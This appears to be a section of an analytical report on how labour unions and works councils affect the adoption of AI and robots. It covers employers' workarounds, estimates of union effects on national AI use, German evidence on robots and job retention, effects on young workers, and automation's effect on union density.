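An employer with several sites can introduce AI first where no union contract applies. Bradley and colleagues describe a similar move by Boeing, which decided in 2009 to build its Dreamliner aircraft in South Carolina, a right-to-work state, instead of expanding in Washington State. Its chief executive blamed frequent strikes. Moving an aircraft assembly line is expensive, but a company can redirect customers' emails to another office in an afternoon, so employers can avoid limits on office AI more easily than limits on cranes.

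German employers can also avoid negotiating with a works council by moving work elsewhere. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a consultant to works councils says that global companies increasingly send personnel work to foreign affiliates or service centres to avoid negotiating over sensitive AI analytics. This is a single account from someone who works for the councils, so it is evidence that the practice exists but not of how common it is.

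The same study describes a company that makes shift-planning software and keeps personal data out of its forecasts of patient numbers and shop visits. This lets it avoid stricter data protection rules and the need for works council consent. The law thus changed the kind of tool on offer before any council had to object, in a way employees might welcome. A less welcome tactic is to play down the AI in a product so that the council doesn't look at it closely.

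Companies can also hire a contractor that uses AI instead of buying the tool themselves. The union may then have to rely on its contract's outsourcing rules, because its own employer hasn't introduced any technology. A survey might also count the company as not using AI, even though software now does work that its employees used to do.

A firm under a layoff ban can still adopt the technology on schedule and cut jobs by not replacing workers who leave. A study of adoption dates would therefore find that the ban had no effect, even though it had protected existing staff.

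The most common way around formal controls is for employees to use AI on their own initiative. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 10,000 German employees in the second half of 2024 and found that 64% used AI tools at work. Only about a third of these users said their employer had introduced the main tool they used. In a separate survey of 410 German personnel managers, reported in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, 183 described informal AI use regardless of company policy.

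A notice clause usually applies when the employer introduces a tool, so it won't cover an employee who opens a chatbot in a private browser window. A union can therefore delay an official product for six months while much of the staff already uses something similar. Unions may not want to stop this unofficial use, since many of their members find the tools useful.

Official adoption still matters because informal use tends to be limited. Arntz and colleagues found that only 20% of employees used AI frequently. People whose employer had provided their main tool used it more, received more training and reported larger productivity gains, but they also faced more supervision by AI. A union that slows official adoption could therefore protect its members from some monitoring, but they could also miss out on training and productivity gains.

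### How much could unions slow national adoption?

Low coverage limits how much American unions can directly reduce national AI use. About 130 million workers have no union representation, according to Axios. If covered workers would otherwise use AI as much as everyone else, the percentage drop in national use equals the share of workers affected times the percentage drop among them.

The table applies this formula to the 43% of American workers who used generative AI in early 2026. Henseke's figure for late 2024 is 26%, so use grew by roughly 1.2 percentage points a month. The final column shows how long growth at that pace would take to make up the difference.

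| Workers affected | Assumed cut in their AI use | National use without the cut | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated 4% with contract terms on monitoring and automated management | Half | 43.9% | Under 1 month |
| All 11.2% under union contracts | One fifth | 44.0% | Under 1 month |
| All 11.2% under union contracts | Half | 45.6% | About 2 months |
| All 11.2% under union contracts | All of it | 48.4% | About 4½ months |

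The last row is an upper limit, not a realistic estimate, since many unionised teachers and journalists already use AI. Even the third row is probably too high, because few contracts restrict AI and unions are rare in computing and finance, where people use AI most.

The calculation leaves out some indirect effects. A non-union employer might hold back on AI to avoid giving its staff a reason to organise, or copy the terms of a unionised rival. Unions can also win laws that apply to everyone. But non-union companies may take customers from unionised ones that adopt AI slowly, which would reduce the national effect. The table also leaves out how much other businesses depend on the workers it counts. A few thousand port clerks are a tiny share of the workforce, but importers across the country depend on them.

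Unions could make a visible difference in a few sectors. In education, training and library jobs, where union contracts cover 35.9% of workers, halving AI use among covered staff would reduce use across the field by about 18%. Schools can't move to another state, and public schools have few competitors, so formal limits on AI there could last. But those limits would do little to stop teachers from planning lessons with a chatbot at home.

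The East Coast ports are the clearest case, because the dockers' ban on clerical AI applies along the whole coast. Film is a weaker case, because the actors' and writers' agreements bind all the major studios but independent producers can work outside them. News is weaker still, because although Politico's journalists got two AI products withdrawn, readers can get AI summaries of the same news from companies that have no agreement with the NewsGuild.

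## Do unions change who gains and who loses?

Worker representation seems to affect who gains and who loses from a new technology more than how fast the technology spreads. When German factories installed their first robots, works councils helped existing workers keep their jobs and pay, and older workers benefited most. Some of the losses probably fell on people the factories would otherwise have hired. There seems to be no comparable study of generative AI, so most of the evidence comes from industrial robots.

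### How the German study worked

Findeisen and colleagues used the 2019 round of an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces to identify plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They linked these plants to social security records, which allowed them to track workers' jobs and pay even after they left a plant, including any displaced by robots.

The main comparison covers production workers aged 25 to 60 who had worked at the plant for at least two years before it began using robots. It leaves out specialists hired to run the robots, because including them could have hidden losses among existing staff. Findeisen and colleagues paired each worker with a similar one at a plant that had never used robots. The two workers were of the same sex, worked in the same broad occupation and industry, and had similar pay, experience and plant size. Either both plants had a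 works council or neither did. The sample included 17,721 people in 718 plants.

Suppose that three years later, 90% of the workers at robot plants with a council are still there, compared with 86% of their matches at plants without robots. The robots seem to have raised retention by four points. If the figure is 88% for both groups at plants without a council, robots made no difference there, and the study attributes the four points to the council. The study also subtracts any gap that existed before the robots arrived. Economists call this a triple difference because it compares before with after, robots with no robots, and councils with no councils.

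### Who kept their jobs and pay

| Effect of the first robots on existing production workers, after about three years | No works council | Works council |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same plant | No clear change | About 4 points more |
| Employed anywhere | About 1 point fewer | No change |
| Pay of routine manual workers who stayed | Down about 3.5% | No clear change |
| Pay of other production workers who stayed | No clear change | No clear change |

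Only about 12% of these workers had left their plant after three years, so four percentage points is a large effect. Councils kept younger and older people in their jobs at similar rates, but this mattered more to older workers because younger ones who lost a job soon found another, while those aged 55 to 60 often didn't. Without a council, the robots reduced this older group's chance of having any job by about three points. Councils raised that chance by about two points.

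The wage result reflects avoided pay cuts rather than raises. German works councils can't bargain over basic pay, but they can influence an employee's pay grade. When a robot takes over a machine operator's main task, the employer may want to move the operator to a lower grade. *Technologisation*, a summary from ZEW, which published the study, quotes ZEW researcher Oliver Schlenker as saying that councils prevent this loss for workers in easily automated jobs. The estimate for older workers points in the same direction but is less precise.

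Some other workers may have earned less because of this protection. In a later policy article, Findeisen and colleagues report that councils also limited the earnings gains of non-production workers, such as office staff. This kept inequality within the plant from rising, but workers who would otherwise have earned more from the robots, such as engineers, might reasonably object.

Councils improved retention mainly where employers could easily find replacements. The difference was clear in the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy. Elsewhere, plants without a council kept their workers at similar rates because they would have struggled to replace them. A job-security clause is therefore likely to be worth most in a downturn or in an occupation with too many applicants, which is also when unions have the least leverage to win one.

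### What the employers got

Having a council didn't seem to hurt employers. Those with councils were about as likely as others to adopt robots and used about as many per worker, but the share of their robots that were large, fenced-off machines was 17 percentage points higher. These machines tend to be more productive than cheap collaborative robots.

Plants with a council also trained more people. Before the robots arrived, the share of staff trained each year was about five percentage points higher in these plants than in those without a council. The gap widened to almost 15 points around the time of adoption, then shrank to seven. The extra training reached workers in jobs that require no vocational qualification, only 18% of whom had previously received training in a typical year, whereas the usual complaint about retraining is that it goes mainly to people who already have good qualifications.

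Output per worker, measured by value added, was about 12% higher in council plants before adoption and about 30% higher afterwards. The later gap is statistically clear, but it is less certain that the gap grew, because the earlier estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could already have been 30%. These comparisons cover fewer than 300 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues describe them as patterns rather than proof that councils caused the gains.

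### How much weight the results can bear

Employees have to organise an election to set up a works council, and plants with councils tend to be larger and more productive and to pay better. Matching removes differences that appear in the records, but not unrecorded ones such as how decently managers treat people. The main result held when the researchers allowed for plant size and for other investments made at the same time. However, they calculated the margins of error as if each matched pair were independent. Workers at one plant share the same managers and order book, so the true margins are probably wider.

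A robot also differs from generative AI because it arrives on a particular date, costs a lot and takes over physical tasks. Generative AI may instead spread through hundreds of employees' browsers and change a small part of each job. German councils can object to individual dismissals, and an employer may have to go to court to override them. Few American unions have a comparable right unless their contract contains a strong layoff ban. The study is therefore good evidence that representation can protect existing workers without holding back investment, but it is a poor guide to how many jobs an ordinary AI clause would save.

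An earlier study, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021), supports the result on retention. It covers 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014 and estimates that each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Robots made existing factory workers more likely to stay at their original plant, and about three-quarters of this effect came from workers who changed occupation there. The effect on retention was twice as large in regions with above-average union membership.

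This comparison has the same weakness as the one between plants, since regions with strong unions differ in other ways. Comparisons between countries are harder still. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) finds that labour costs explain much of why robots affect countries differently, and that robots raised employment most where those costs were low or average. Unions are often strong in high-wage countries, so a researcher could easily credit or blame unions for an effect of high wages.

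### Do young applicants pay for it?

The German plant study has direct evidence that protecting existing workers leaves fewer openings for others. Around the time of adoption, plants with a council hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year than similar plants without one. The average adopter hired 14. Total employment was no different, so councils changed who filled the jobs, in favour of people who already worked there.

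The critics' best evidence comes from American cities since 1980. *Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) compares cities where unions were strong in routine manual occupations, such as assembly work, with cities where they were weak. During the 1980s, the share of workers under 30 in such jobs fell by an extra 11% in the strongly unionised cities, and their wages fell by an extra 9% relative to the average for those occupations.

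Huetsch explains this by the cost of dismissing union members. An employer that expects to automate for decades will avoid hiring people it may later have to pay to remove, so it starts shrinking its workforce early. The total number of routine jobs did fall faster in strongly unionised cities at first, but by 2020 the decline in other cities had mostly caught up. Strong unions were also common in steel and car towns, which suffered badly from recession and foreign competition in the early 1980s. Some of the losses attributed to unions may therefore have had other causes.

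*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) finds a similar pattern across 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. Its estimates imply that an extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a rise of about 1.3 percentage points in the share of under-35s in industrial jobs in a country where 10% of workers belong to a union, but a fall of about 2.6 points where 60% do. Workers with little education also lost industrial jobs in strongly unionised countries, while graduates gained them.

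Haapanala and colleagues warn against reading their results as cause and effect. They found no clear rise in unemployment among the young people who missed out on industrial work. For workers with little education, unemployment stayed low and steady in countries with strong unions. In countries with weak unions, it started higher but fell as robots spread, ending at about the same level.

The evidence from German regions suggests the opposite. Dauth and colleagues found that young people bore about half of the loss of manufacturing jobs, because factories hired fewer new entrants. But the loss among young people was about a third as large in regions with strong unions as in regions with weak ones. The estimates are too imprecise to show that unions helped the young, but they don't suggest that unions hurt them. One possible reason is that German unions and employers together help run the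 apprenticeship system, which gives factories a regular intake of young people that American plants lacked.

### Entry-level jobs and AI

Young people in AI-exposed occupations already seem to be losing out. Using records from the American payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Employment among more experienced people in the same occupations held steady.

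The cause is still uncertain, because technology companies were cutting back in the same years after a hiring boom. But *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) also found that junior employment declined at American firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing more.

Unions can't be the main reason for the fall in junior hiring, because they are so rare in American technology and finance that most of these employers had no job-security clause to work around. Employers probably cut junior hiring first because it is easier than dismissing people, and because AI can do many of the tasks that juniors used to learn on.

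A layoff ban could still make things worse for applicants. Suppose a software team of 100 needs only 90 people next year, and ten will leave anyway. Without a ban, the company might also replace five experienced people with graduates who cost less. With a ban, those five keep their jobs and the company hires nobody. How often this happens is unknown, because no study appears to compare entry-level hiring at unionised and non-union employers that use AI.

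### Insiders and outsiders

Critics see the evidence on young workers as an example of a general problem with unions. In insider–outsider theory, a union serves people with secure jobs, and if it can't prevent a harmful change, its second-best option is to shift the harm onto someone else. Haapanala and colleagues contrast this with power resources theory, in which a strong and united labour movement brings more equality and lower unemployment for workers in general. Their results on industrial jobs fit insider–outsider theory better, but their results on unemployment don't fit either theory very well.

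The critics are right that people who are never hired lose out just as dismissed workers do, even if nobody can name them. Job-security clauses may also favour people who already have more. A 55-year-old with a protected salary and a nearly paid-off mortgage might well be better off than a graduate looking for work. When unions push young people out of one occupation, those people compete for jobs in another. In Huetsch's model, this lowers wages there too, even for workers with no connection to the union or the technology.

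A reasonable reply is that older workers have more to lose. In the German plants, displaced younger workers soon found other jobs, while those over 55 often stayed out of work. Huetsch's model also suggests that existing workers gain more than new ones lose. In the model, strong unions reduced existing workers' losses from automation by up to 4% of lifetime consumption and increased new entrants' losses by up to 2%. These are the largest effects on any age group, not averages, and new entrants arrive every year. Even so, it can be fair to give more protection to workers who chose their trade 30 years before the machine existed, because new entrants can still choose another.

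This reply works less well for AI, because the case for protecting existing staff at applicants' expense depends on applicants having better jobs to go to. Dauth and colleagues found that young Germans in regions with many robots became more likely to get a degree and take jobs with more abstract work. Generative AI is affecting many of those jobs. If a graduate can't become a junior programmer, it is much less obvious which growing occupation to enter, or how long it will stay safe.

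Unions could also bargain for applicants. A contract could require a minimum intake of trainees, or bar the employer from using attrition to cut junior posts below an agreed number. New York's electricians made a version of this bargain when they recruited apprentices in 1962. Such a clause would cost the employer money and might leave trainees with too little useful work, so it would suit an occupation that will still need experienced people in ten years. A company that stops training juniors will eventually run short of seniors, which gives some employers a reason to agree.

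### When machines weaken the union

Robots also affect unions. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, studied 15 western European countries between 2002 and 2018 and found that union density fell more in regions more exposed to robots.

Most of these countries publish no regional membership figures, so Agnolin and colleagues estimated them. They used a large survey to calculate how likely different kinds of worker were to belong to a union, then used census data to count how many of each kind lived in a region. These estimates closely matched official figures in Norway and Finland. Strong unions might lead employers to buy more robots, so to estimate the effect of robots, the researchers relied on worldwide advances in computing, which no region's unions could have caused.

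The decline came from a shift in where people worked, not from members leaving their unions. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear fall in density within the industries that adopted robots, but those industries had been more unionised to begin with, and their share of employment shrank. In a hypothetical region with 300 factory workers, 40% of them in a union, and 700 service workers, 10% of them in a union, density is 19%. If robots shift 50 jobs from factories to services and membership rates stay the same in both, density falls to 17.5%.

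The new jobs are harder to organise. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a short IZA World of Labor article by the same researchers, points to small firms, high staff turnover and insecure work in shops, hotels and personal care. A car plant employs thousands of people with similar grievances at one site. A union would have to win over staff at hundreds of cafés to reach as many people, and many of them might leave before it finished.

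The effect is smaller than the study's title suggests. A typical increase in robot exposure lowered a region's union density by about 0.2 percentage points, after allowing for national trends. Density across these countries fell by almost 0.4 points in an average year from all causes. The effects may have added up as robots arrived year after year, but they clearly explain only part of the decline.

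### What happens to the protection

A shrinking membership matters most where workers' protection depends on the number of members. If an employer automates half the jobs in an American bargaining unit, the contract may stay in force unchanged, but fewer people pay for the union's lawyers and fewer can strike to renew the contract. A layoff ban doesn't solve this problem. New York's printers kept their guarantees to the end, but by then their union had few members left and little bargaining power. Unions therefore have a selfish reason to care about young applicants, because only they can replace retiring members.

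Some European protections depend less on union membership. In France only about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but the government extends agreements to whole industries, so they cover nearly every employee. A German works council keeps its legal rights no matter how few of the employees who elect it are union members. Even these systems need unions to negotiate the agreements and train the council members, and they need politicians to keep the law in place. Agnolin and colleagues cite research by Balcazar, which found that US districts with more robots had fewer union members and representatives who were less responsive to unions. Unions that lose members to automation may therefore also find it harder to win protection through legislation.

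AI may not reduce union density the way robots did. Robots replaced workers in some of the most unionised industries, whereas AI is spreading fastest in offices with few union members. If AI removed programming jobs and more people went to work in schools, American union coverage and membership would rise even if unions organised no new workplaces. But if AI mainly replaced journalists, public-sector clerks and telephone company staff, the unions that have bargained most over AI would be among the first to shrink.
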